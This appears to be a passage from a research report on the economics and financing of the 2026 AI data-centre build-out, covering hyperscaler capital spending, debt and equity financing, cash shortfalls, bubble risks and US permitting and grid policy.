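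In October 2026, Zuckerberg recalled the decision on the Cheeky Pint podcast. He said he was preparing to "write this check for like, I don't know, $100 billion or $200 billion" and asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that Wang could offer little more than a "vibe report" and said success had been "not clear at all". Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive. At Meta's 2026 rate of capital spending, $200 billion would cover about 17 months.

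This fits one part of the test, because Meta committed the money before it knew whether the returns would justify it. But a bet that will probably fail can still be rational if the payoff is large enough, and Zuckerberg gave neither the odds nor the size of the payoff. Li also gave her warnings before Meta's leaders went ahead, so they did not skip the check. This would be a clearer case of speed culture if she had been unable to speak up.

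Zuckerberg also told the story on the day Meta released a model that it considered equal to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, when the gamble looked brave rather than reckless. His remarks are good evidence that he believes being late is worse than overspending, but weaker evidence that this belief caused the spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all plan to spend more than Meta in 2026, and their large cloud businesses can explain that spending.

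### Releasing a model early

The same reasoning applies to releasing a finished model, where the check is testing for dangerous behaviour and other faults. A week of testing costs a lab much less than a week without electricity, because the previous model stays on sale and the chips keep working. The lab loses only the extra revenue the new model would bring.

Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by a fifth. A week's delay then postpones about $77 million of revenue. The cost would be much higher if a rival were about to release a better model and take customers permanently. Skipping the delay could then be a calculated response to competition, but it would point to a speed culture if no rival release were near and testers still had doubts.

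### The case for building fast

Defenders of speed argue that people learn by building, and xAI's experience gives some support for this. After installing 100,000 chips in 122 days, it added another 100,000 in 92. Some of the speedup must have come from already having the building and the staff. Still, a company that had accepted the original quotes would have been waiting for its first building when xAI was running 200,000 chips. xAI also had a pressing need for the chips, since it had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on only 8,000.

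Learning by building works best when mistakes show up quickly and the builder suffers the consequences. A badly installed cable fails within hours and an engineer replaces it, but illness from polluted air can take years to appear, and it is the neighbours who get sick. The NAACP estimated in its complaint that the 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it now puts the plant's potential at more than 5,000. No court has tested these figures, and xAI would learn little about their accuracy from its own operations, because the turbines power the chips however much they pollute. The dispute can also make building harder for other companies, and Mother Jones traces much of the national opposition to data centres to Memphis.

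Demand and the losses from waiting are good reasons to build quickly, but they do not justify skipping a check that would take little time. xAI says it saved about 20 months in Memphis. Most of that came from using an old factory and renting equipment. If it had applied for an air permit on the first day and waited for approval, it would have lost about two of those months, assuming the county had acted as quickly as it later did.

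## Where the money comes from

Capital is abundant when neither its price nor its terms force a builder to wait for proof of demand. The terms can matter more than the price. For example, a builder can start construction at once with money at 6 per cent from an investor who does not ask how it will be used, but must wait for a 5 per cent bank loan that is released only once a customer has signed a ten-year contract.

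By this definition, capital was abundant for the largest technology companies in 2026 and less so for small ones. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a type of bond, in the third quarter for general corporate purposes, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. It could therefore spend the money on a site with no tenants. A small cloud company that borrows against its chips usually has to show the lender a signed contract first.

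### Money backed by the whole company

The simplest source is operating cash, the money a company has left from its sales after paying its running costs. Managers can spend it without asking outsiders. If a site fails, the shareholders bear the whole loss through lower profits.

A corporate bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company promises interest and full repayment on a set date, however its individual projects perform. If one of Alphabet's data centres stands empty, Alphabet can still pay the interest from its search advertising revenue. Shareholders lose first, and bondholders lose only if the company as a whole cannot pay. Bondholders therefore have little reason to ask whether a particular data centre has customers. Some will also wait a very long time to be repaid. Kuehn (2026), in *Who Builds, Wins*, points to a 100-year bond from Alphabet, which expects its servers to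 last six years.

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares. The buyers get part of its future profits, existing shareholders are left with a smaller part, and both lose if the infrastructure does not pay off. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion this way. According to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*, the plan includes $25 billion in common stock at $625 a share, about $12.5 billion in preferred shares that convert into common stock, and up to $60 billion in shares sold gradually at market prices. Only the first two parts are under way. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) describes the shares in the $60 billion part as new and nonvoting, which keeps Zuckerberg in control. Investors who own these shares can sell them if they think Meta is building too fast, but they cannot vote to slow it down.

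Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, can buy any of these securities or take stakes in the sites. If an investment fails, the state loses public savings. Kuehn names Singapore's GIC and Temasek and the United Arab Emirates' Mubadala, and argues that such funds are no longer passive because their money influences where companies build. He considers private capital, rather than government, the main driver of the build-out.

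### Money tied to one site or its chips

Private credit means loans that investment funds make directly to borrowers, without going through a bank or the public bond market. The funds' money comes mainly from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people, who bear any losses beyond the borrower's own stake. A fund can negotiate unusual terms quickly and does not have to publish them, so outsiders often cannot tell how much risk it has taken.

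These lenders often finance a separate company that exists only to own one site or one batch of chips. That company buys the equipment, leases it to a technology firm and repays its lenders out of the rent. On 26 October, SpaceX said that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to it, with total principal payments of about $40 billion. SpaceX avoids paying for all the chips upfront, but if it stopped making payments, the affiliate would have to find another user for second-hand chips. If the payments were spread evenly over four years, the replacement cycle in the Carnegie model, SpaceX would owe about $830 million a month before interest, even for chips that had no electricity to run them.

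Some lenders accept the chips as security. CoreWeave announced a $2.3 billion loan of this kind in August 2023, led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. In a typical arrangement, a subsidiary holds both the chips and the customer contracts, the lender releases money as the chips arrive, and the customers' payments go to the lender before the owner. If a customer drops out, the lender can seize and sell the chips.

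How well this protects the lender depends on how fast the chips lose value. Suppose a company borrows $4 billion against a $5 billion cluster and repays it evenly over five years, while the chips lose 35 per cent of their remaining value each year. After one year, the company owes $3.2 billion and the chips are worth $3.25 billion. After two years, it owes $2.4 billion on chips worth $2.1 billion. A default then would leave the lender about $300 million short, on top of the cost of removing and selling the equipment. A careful lender therefore cares more about the customer's contract than about the chips.

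### When suppliers become investors

A chip maker can also help pay for its own sales by investing in a customer. Nvidia has agreed to invest $3 billion in Meta's share sale and AMD $1 billion, as The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* reports. In February, Meta had agreed to buy about $50 billion of equipment from Nvidia and about $60 billion from AMD. The AMD agreement also gave Meta warrants, or rights to acquire shares, for roughly 10 per cent of AMD, so Meta and AMD may end up owning part of each other.

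Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. The concern is smaller for Meta, because $4 billion is less than 4 per cent of the two purchase agreements and Meta has large advertising profits to pay the rest. It is more serious when the customer is a lab that depends on investors. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless and the chip maker has lost the $3 billion it spent making the chips. Other investors may lose more if they took those sales as proof of demand and bid up the chip maker's shares.

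Nvidia took part in 121 funding rounds in 2026 up to late October, compared with 13 in 2022, according to Dealroom data cited by The Free Press Journal. The number of deals does not show how much of Nvidia's money came back as chip orders.

Cloud companies have a similar relationship with the labs. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and also rent it computing power. When Anthropic's valuation rises, they record a profit without receiving any cash. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. In the same quarter, paper gains on Anthropic and SpaceX made up about $77 billion, or 69 per cent, of Alphabet's $112 billion profit, as Fortune (2026) reported. Alphabet could not spend those gains on infrastructure. Investors seem to have recognised this, since its shares fell by almost 7 per cent after the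 results.

### Meta's Louisiana site

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines several of these sources. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit and property investor, formed a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds took 80 per cent and Meta kept 20. According to Meta's announcement, the venture would spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

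Meta contributed the land and the construction already under way. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took about $3 billion out. The venture borrowed much of the money by privately selling bonds due in 2049 to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors.

Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus. The first lease runs for only four years, with options to extend. Such a short lease would normally worry anyone lending until 2049, because few other tenants could use a site this large. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

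Meta is due to start paying rent in 2029, according to Fitzgerald. If it left at the end of the first lease, in 2033, the bonds would have 16 years left to run. The loss would fall first on Meta, up to the cap, then on the venture's owners, including Meta, and then on the bondholders. Meta can leave early, but leaving would be expensive, so the arrangement is close to a long-term debt. However, Meta keeps the venture's bonds off its balance sheet, and the $80.92 billion of long-term debt it reported for September 2026 excludes them.

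The $27 billion does not pay for chips. Bank of America found that IT equipment makes up 80 per cent of the cost of current data centres. If the same is true of Hyperion, equipping it would cost around $108 billion more. Meta has to find that money elsewhere, such as from its advertising profits, its $30 billion bond sale or the new shares.

Investors probably paid for Hyperion because of Meta's creditworthiness. They had a lease and a guarantee from a very profitable company, but no evidence that anyone would buy the AI services the site was meant to run. Outside investors' share of this project and the similar one in Texas is about $33 billion, almost as much as Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

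### The cash shortfall of 2026

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. When it is negative, a company has to use its reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Amazon's and Meta's were also negative in the third quarter. The table gives that quarter's figures in billions of dollars.

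| | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | c. 1 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 24.6 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 10.6 |

Amazon's year-earlier figure is the three-company total of $36.4 billion, which Finance.ua took from the Financial Times, minus the figures for the other two companies.

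Press reports put Amazon's shortfall at either $33.5 billion or $42.4 billion. Both are correct, because the first covers July to September and the second, from Amazon's own release, covers the twelve months to the end of September. The second is easy to confuse with Amazon's operating cash flow for the quarter, which also happened to be $42.4 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026) gives an outflow of $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June. Replacing the third quarter of 2025 with that of 2026 brings this to about $42 billion, which matches Amazon's figure. Amazon's capital expenditure in this table is lower than the $78.7 billion given earlier because it excludes finance leases and is net of incentives and proceeds from sales.

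Amazon's free cash flow has been negative before, by $23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, and it later recovered. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a one-off $5.2 billion European fine it paid during the quarter, but without the fine its free cash flow would still have been negative by almost $4 billion. Alphabet also spent cash on a stock of its own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies.

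Microsoft had free cash flow of $18.6 billion, according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Late deliveries by suppliers contributed, because Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and leases instead of the planned $50 billion or so. Even if it had paid the whole difference in cash, it would have had about $14 billion left.

The companies have borrowed heavily to pay for the increase. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds (those rated unlikely to default) in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian outlet LaC News24. The total is plausible, because Amazon's $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the third quarter and Alphabet's notes add up to almost $77 billion. But the same article says big technology companies will borrow at about 11 per cent, far too high for borrowers with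 such good ratings, so the $218 billion figure may also be wrong.

Alphabet increased its planned share sales to $84.75 billion in June, and sold $12.4 billion of shares at market prices in the third quarter. At the end of September it had $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for about seven years, so it was probably preparing for much larger bills. It expects capital expenditure to rise significantly in 2027. Meta has less to draw on, with $82.45 billion in cash and securities, only slightly more than its long-term debt.

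Forecasters expect the shortfall to last. 王 reports that S&P expects six large builders (the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers' capital expenditure could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash from operations. Even then, operating cash would pay for about 86 per cent of that expenditure.

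### How much of the pace depends on outside money

The hyperscalers did not directly need outside money to build in the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together still had cash left over. A year later, cash from their operations covered 72 per cent of their capital expenditure. Without borrowing, share sales or reserves, they would have had to spend about $45 billion less in the quarter, roughly half of the increase since the year before. Outside capital now helps to sustain the growth, though it did not start the boom. Losing it would affect the companies differently. Alphabet could draw on its reserves for years, while Microsoft needed earlier deliveries more than money.

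This calculation leaves out investor money that reaches the hyperscalers through their customers. When a lab raises $10 billion from investors and spends it on cloud rental, the cloud company counts the rent as operating cash. If investors stopped funding the labs, the hyperscalers would lose some of that cash. SpaceX is more exposed to a loss of investor funding. It plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua, and the Apollo lease would cover only about a seventh of the 2027 amount.

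Easy money lets a company order chips and transformers before it has customers. Once it has spent the money, it has new reasons to hurry. A builder that borrows $27 billion at 6.5 per cent owes about $146 million in interest every month, whether or not the site is open. The loss from delay in the Carnegie model already includes this cost, as a charge of 6 per cent a year for time. But a company using its own cash can accept that loss, perhaps to wait for a safety inspection or a better chip, while a borrower has to make its payments on fixed dates or its lenders may take the site.

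Contracts with suppliers have a similar effect. They secure scarce equipment, but a company that decides to slow down may still have to pay for things it no longer wants. Alphabet's purchase commitments and other obligations rose from more than $800 billion in July to $1.08 trillion at the end of September. Some stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Meta has committed about $825 billion.

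Investors worry that companies are overspending, but also that they will fall behind rivals by spending too little, according to CNA. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 per cent after its October results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Freedom Bunker reports that Amazon's cloud business grew by 39 per cent, its fastest rate in almost five years, but many investors had hoped for 42 per cent. A company cannot easily address both concerns, because faster cloud growth needs more data centres.

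Concern about overspending has had little visible effect on spending plans so far. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the October results, according to Finance.ua, yet Amazon and Alphabet kept their spending plans for 2026 and said they would spend more in 2027. Pressure from investors may take longer to work because companies placed many of this year's orders long ago. It may also be weak because the largest builders can still raise money easily after a bad week in the market.

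### Official warnings and the companies' reply

Central banks worry about how a large fall in the value of AI investments would affect the wider public. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, noted that five companies made up close to 30 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, the highest concentration in 50 years. A saver who owns an ordinary index fund therefore has a large stake in the AI build-out, perhaps without knowing it.

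The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that if AI share prices fell sharply, losses on this lending could worsen the damage to the financial system. Both warnings came before the cash shortfalls of 2026, which have made part of the concern more pressing.

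Hidden leverage is borrowing that does not appear where an investor would look for it. Meta's guarantee in Louisiana is an example, and so are Alphabet's backstops, which are promises to pay if another company cannot. In July, Fortune found that Alphabet's obligations included about $51 billion of backstops for other companies' data centres. A backstop lets a small developer borrow on Alphabet's credit and moves part of any loss to Alphabet's shareholders. 王 reports that S&P is also watching contractual commitments that resemble debt.

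When private credit funds lose money on loans to data centres, the losses can spread to banks that never made such loans, because banks lend to the funds. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report* put American and European banks' exposure to funds and other non-bank financial firms at about $4.5 trillion. Probably only a small part of that involves AI, but the amount is hard for outsiders to establish because the funds publish so little about their loans.

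The companies reply that they can afford to build and that customers are waiting. "We can fund this plan," Jassy told investors in October. He admitted that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said the opportunity would not last. Amazon had just reported a record quarterly operating profit of $28.1 billion. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue it has not yet earned.

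The value of those contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in contracted revenue, and OpenAI relies on investors to pay its bills. Jassy's answer is convincing for Amazon, which could absorb several failed sites, but not for a pension fund whose loan depends on one building and one tenant.

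## Whether building ahead of demand is rational

Critics often call the build-out a bubble, which can mean any of four problems, each of which can occur without the others. A company builds ahead of demand when it starts a site before customers have committed to using it. An industry overbuilds when it has more capacity than it can sell, at prices that cover the cost, before the equipment goes out of date. Shares are overpriced when they cost more than the company's future profits justify. Debt is fragile when a modest setback, such as the loss of one tenant, would leave the borrower unable to pay.

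A cloud company that opens a site in January and fills it by June has built ahead of demand but has not overbuilt. An industry can overbuild even if every site has a signed tenant, because the tenants may have ordered more computing than their customers turn out to want. Shares in a company with full data centres are overpriced if investors bought them expecting profits to double and profits rise by only half. A smaller company with full data centres can still go bankrupt if it has to renew a large loan when nobody is lending.

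### The case for building early

The argument for building before customers sign has three premises: the market for AI will be very large, companies that arrive late will get little of it, and builders can use any surplus capacity later. If all three hold, a company is better off building too much and paying some extra interest than building too little and losing the market. Zuckerberg's remark about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars depends on this comparison.

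The market is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, more than twice the first quarter's. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose about 45 per cent "from a year ago", but this must mean since the second quarter, because a 45 per cent rise over a year would put revenue far below $11.6 billion. If so, third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and quarterly growth had slowed.

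OpenAI's revenue growth may have paused. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. (A figure of $70 billion had circulated earlier because investors adjusted OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners.) Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that it was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20 per cent below the company's target. OpenAI replied that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut prices on some models, so even a very large market might not be very profitable.

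Evidence that late entrants lose is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. A lab that believes this has a strong reason to get chips early. Yet several companies have caught up. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion, more than OpenAI's, though the two companies count revenue differently. SpaceX began selling cloud services only in 2026 and already has about 3 per cent of the market. However, it already had Colossus, so it was late with a product but not with compute.

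Being late also matters less to a cloud company than to an AI lab. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, the cloud company may be able to rent the same machines to Anthropic.

The third premise, that builders can use surplus capacity later, is much more plausible for a building than for the chips inside it. The size of the difference depends on how long each lasts.

### How much revenue the equipment needs

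Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. The yearly capital charge is the fixed amount the equipment must earn each year to repay its cost and provide that return. The formula is the same as for a mortgage payment:

C = K × r / [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

Here K is the cost, r the required return and n the life in years. The result is $26.4 billion a year. On average, $20 billion of this repays the purchase price, and $6.4 billion is the return on the part of the price not yet repaid.

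The company must also pay for electricity, staff, sales and research. If these take half of its revenue, it has a 50 per cent margin before the capital charge and needs about $53 billion in revenue a year for all five years. The table shows the revenue needed, in billions of dollars a year, for different equipment lifetimes. The last column assumes a 70 per cent margin, which might suit a company that only rents out chips.

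| Life of equipment | Capital charge | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 40.2 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| Five years | 26.4 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| Eight years | 18.7 | 37.5 | 26.8 |

Equipment that lasts three years needs more than twice the yearly revenue to recover its cost as equipment that lasts eight. A chip's lifespan here is the time it is worth running, even if it would work for longer. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds that some AI chips are harder to reuse because they suit only particular software.

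The assumed life also affects reported profits, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life through depreciation. Alphabet uses six years for servers. At that rate, $100 billion of equipment adds $16.7 billion a year to reported expenses. If the equipment is useful for only three years, the true cost is $33.3 billion a year. The company will have overstated its yearly profit by $16.7 billion and must then write off the remaining $50 billion at once. The research firm Gartner, cited by The Business Times, estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of such write-downs by 2030 if AI revenue disappoints.

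The table assumes revenue stays level, but older chips usually rent for less. If revenue fell by 20 per cent each year and the margin stayed at 50 per cent, $100 billion of five-year equipment would have to bring in about $75 billion in its first year and $31 billion in its fifth. Leaving the equipment idle for the first year would lose about a third of the purchase price.

Buildings and grid connections are much cheaper to hold than IT equipment. By Bank of America's split, a $100 billion site has $80 billion of IT equipment and $20 billion of everything else. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 20, the yearly charge is $21.1 billion for the equipment and $2.3 billion for the rest. A company that finishes the building and grid connection a year before it has customers therefore risks about $2.3 billion, or about ten times as much if it also installs the IT equipment.

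This is a good reason to build the shell early and buy the chips late. Companies can't always do that, because they have to order chips well in advance, and a shell designed for one generation of chips may need new cooling for the next. Marciniak also points out that a site's location and power contracts may lose value after a downturn, even if the building remains useful.

### What customers are paying now

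Companies and governments spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 per cent from a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The growth rate had increased for twelve quarters in a row. Sales rose by 39 per cent to $46.0 billion at AWS, by 48 per cent to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure and by 103 per cent to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud. Google's figure includes AI chips sold to other data-centre operators, so its rental business grew by less than 103 per cent.

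Google also says customers want more data-centre capacity than it can supply, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). This is strong evidence against overbuilding so far, but it doesn't show whether customers will fill the sites that open in 2028.

The growth in revenue does not yet cover the spending. Cloud customers were paying about $238 billion a year more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At a 50 per cent margin, and if equipment lasts five years, that would support about $450 billion of equipment. The four hyperscalers spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison is rough, because much of what they bought is not yet running, and Meta uses most of its machines for its own products. The spending figure also leaves out other builders, such as Oracle, whose sales are included in the revenue growth.

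AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, more than its revenue. At that pace, it would spend about $204 billion a year. If 35 per cent goes on buildings that last 20 years, a share similar to Alphabet's, and the rest on equipment that lasts five, AWS would need about $87 billion of extra yearly revenue to pay for one year's spending and about $174 billion to pay for two.

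Jassy projects that AWS will grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40 per cent growth would add about $177 billion to its current rate of $184 billion a year, almost exactly what it needs. Growth of 20 per cent would add only $81 billion. Amazon's spending is therefore rational if its forecast is right, but it leaves little room for error, and Amazon plans to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

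### Labs that pay their own investors

Some of this demand is circular, because it comes from labs in which the cloud companies have invested. This has become less of a concern for Anthropic's current computing bills. In the first half of 2025, its computing costs were 201 per cent of its revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of them. A year later, computing costs were $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue. The same cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models for a fee. These sales made up 48 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), but the money comes from the outside businesses that use the models.

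OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for a modest part of today's cloud revenue. If OpenAI spent all of its revenue on rented computing, and Anthropic still spent 55 per cent of its revenue that way, they would together have paid about $22 billion in the third quarter, or an eighth of the cloud market. Synergy counts a third of that market as specific to AI, and $22 billion is about two-fifths of that third. The labs' share would be higher if OpenAI spent more on computing than it earned.

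Future revenue depends far more on the labs. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which could cover only a small part of those payments. Anthropic's customers or new investors would have to provide the rest.

OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion, over 14 times its yearly revenue, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on the German share-trading site Aktiencheck. Many of the contract values are upper limits, not guaranteed payments. *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026), another Aktiencheck article, attributes about 31 per cent of the roughly $2.5 trillion of signed orders at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon to OpenAI, and 13 per cent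 to Anthropic. These shares come from a chart that a market commentator posted on X, and the cloud companies do not publish a breakdown. The chart's figure for Microsoft, about $280 billion of orders from OpenAI, is at least plausible because it matches the share Microsoft disclosed in January.

A signed order is therefore weaker evidence of demand when the customer is a lab. The order assures the cloud company of a buyer, but the lab placed it years before it could know how much capacity its own customers would use. If OpenAI's revenue stays well below its plans, the industry could have overbuilt even though it had contracts for almost all of the capacity.

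### How investors reacted in October 2026

Meta reported its results on 21 October and raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion. Its shares fell 6.1 per cent the next day, and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a new high. A week later, Alphabet's record fall wiped out nearly $500 billion of its market value. Amazon's shares dropped 7 per cent after its results, reducing its market value by almost $200 billion, according to Finance.ua. The four hyperscalers' combined loss of about $900 billion did not all occur on a single Thursday, as Business Standard reports, because Meta had fallen the week before and Amazon published its results only after trading closed that day.

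On Friday 30 October, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The broader S&P 500 fell by 1.8 per cent. Part of the cause was a poor sales forecast from the chip maker Intel, whose shares fell by as much as 30 per cent.

AI spending was only one of the investors' worries. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports weakness in the older businesses that pay for much of the building. Alphabet's search advertising grew at its slowest pace in five quarters, and the company admitted that it earns less from searches in its AI Mode. Amazon's online stores grew by just 2 per cent. Microsoft's shares lost their initial gains even though its cloud business grew strongly and the company kept its spending in check. The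 falls in share prices are therefore poor evidence that investors believed the industry had built too many data centres.

They are also weak evidence that the shares had been overpriced. Just before most of these results, the seven largest American technology companies traded at less than 24 times their expected yearly earnings, compared with a ten-year average of about 29, according to The Business Times. But Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said the shares had been priced for perfection, in TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. The shares could have been overpriced despite the low ratio, because the ratio depends on profit forecasts. In two months, analysts had raised their estimate of 2027 profit growth from less than 19 per cent to 27 per cent. Those profits would also be smaller if chips lasted three years instead of six.

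Private investors also lowered their valuations of the labs. Some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

The reaction to OpenAI's missed target on 4 December is better evidence of fragile debt. Microsoft's shares fell by 3.7 per cent that day, Oracle's by 9.4 per cent and CoreWeave's by 12.2 per cent. OpenAI accounts for a large share of orders at both Microsoft and Oracle, but Microsoft can pay for its sites from its own cash. Oracle owes about $167 billion including leases, and its credit rating is one step above junk, the grade at which lenders see a substantial risk of default.

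### Railways and fibre

Earlier investment booms show that a useful technology can ruin the people who pay for it. In the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors financed thousands of miles of track. Share prices collapsed after 1845, but many of the lines still carry trains.

The fibre-optic boom of the 1990s is a closer comparison. Marciniak cites figures showing that capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. But internet traffic kept growing, and later companies used the cables. The hyperscalers' spending has grown faster, from about $250 billion in 2024 to a planned $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

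Telecom companies may have overbuilt less in the 1990s than people remember. The economist Christiaan Hogendorn found that they often swapped or leased capacity on each other's networks, so adding up the companies' networks counted some routes more than once. Adding up the AI contracts of labs, cloud companies and neoclouds can also count the same capacity more than once.

The comparison with fibre fails mainly because a chip that sits idle for five years will be worth very little, whereas a cable that nobody used in 2001 could carry traffic in 2006. The hyperscalers already have customers for most of the capacity they have opened, while the telecommunications companies relied heavily on optimistic traffic forecasts. Most of the AI builders are also far richer than those companies were, but Oracle and CoreWeave are more like them, since both have borrowed heavily to build for a few large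 customers.

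## What governments do to speed up or block building

State rivalry here means actions that governments take to get ahead of another state or hold it back, despite some sacrifice. They may have to spend money, give up land, lose exports or anger voters. Speeches require almost no sacrifice, so they are poor evidence of rivalry.

A government can speed up building by removing delays (for example, issuing permits faster), supplying money or land, or securing demand, either by buying computing itself or by steering other buyers towards a favoured supplier. It can also block a rival's building by denying it inputs such as chips. Denial is the easiest of these measures to attribute to rivalry, because the United States would have no reason to keep chips from China if the two were not competing. Faster permits are harder to attribute to rivalry, since a government might also want them for jobs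 or tax revenue.

### American permits, land and power

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 lists tasks for federal agencies but changes no law by itself. An executive order signed the same day directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available.

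The order has limited reach. Federal environmental review generally applies to a data centre only if the project uses federal land or money or needs a federal permit, and most builders use private land. In the disputes over xAI's turbines, a county health department and a state regulator made the key decisions.

The Energy Department also chose four of its own properties for data centres that week, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. At the average American building pace, a data centre with permits at the start of 2026 would open in 2028, so federal land has probably added little or no running capacity yet.

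On 23 October 2025, the Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider rules for connecting "large loads", generally those above 20 megawatts, to the grid. FERC is the independent agency that regulates electricity transmission between states. It reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026).

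In June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for large users, saying this would deliver "speed-to-power" that was critical to the economy and national security. The orders do not change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). The operators had until 17 August to respond, or could ask for up to 90 more days to develop reforms (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026). FERC left the original proceeding open, so it could still write a national rule (McGuireWoods, 2026).

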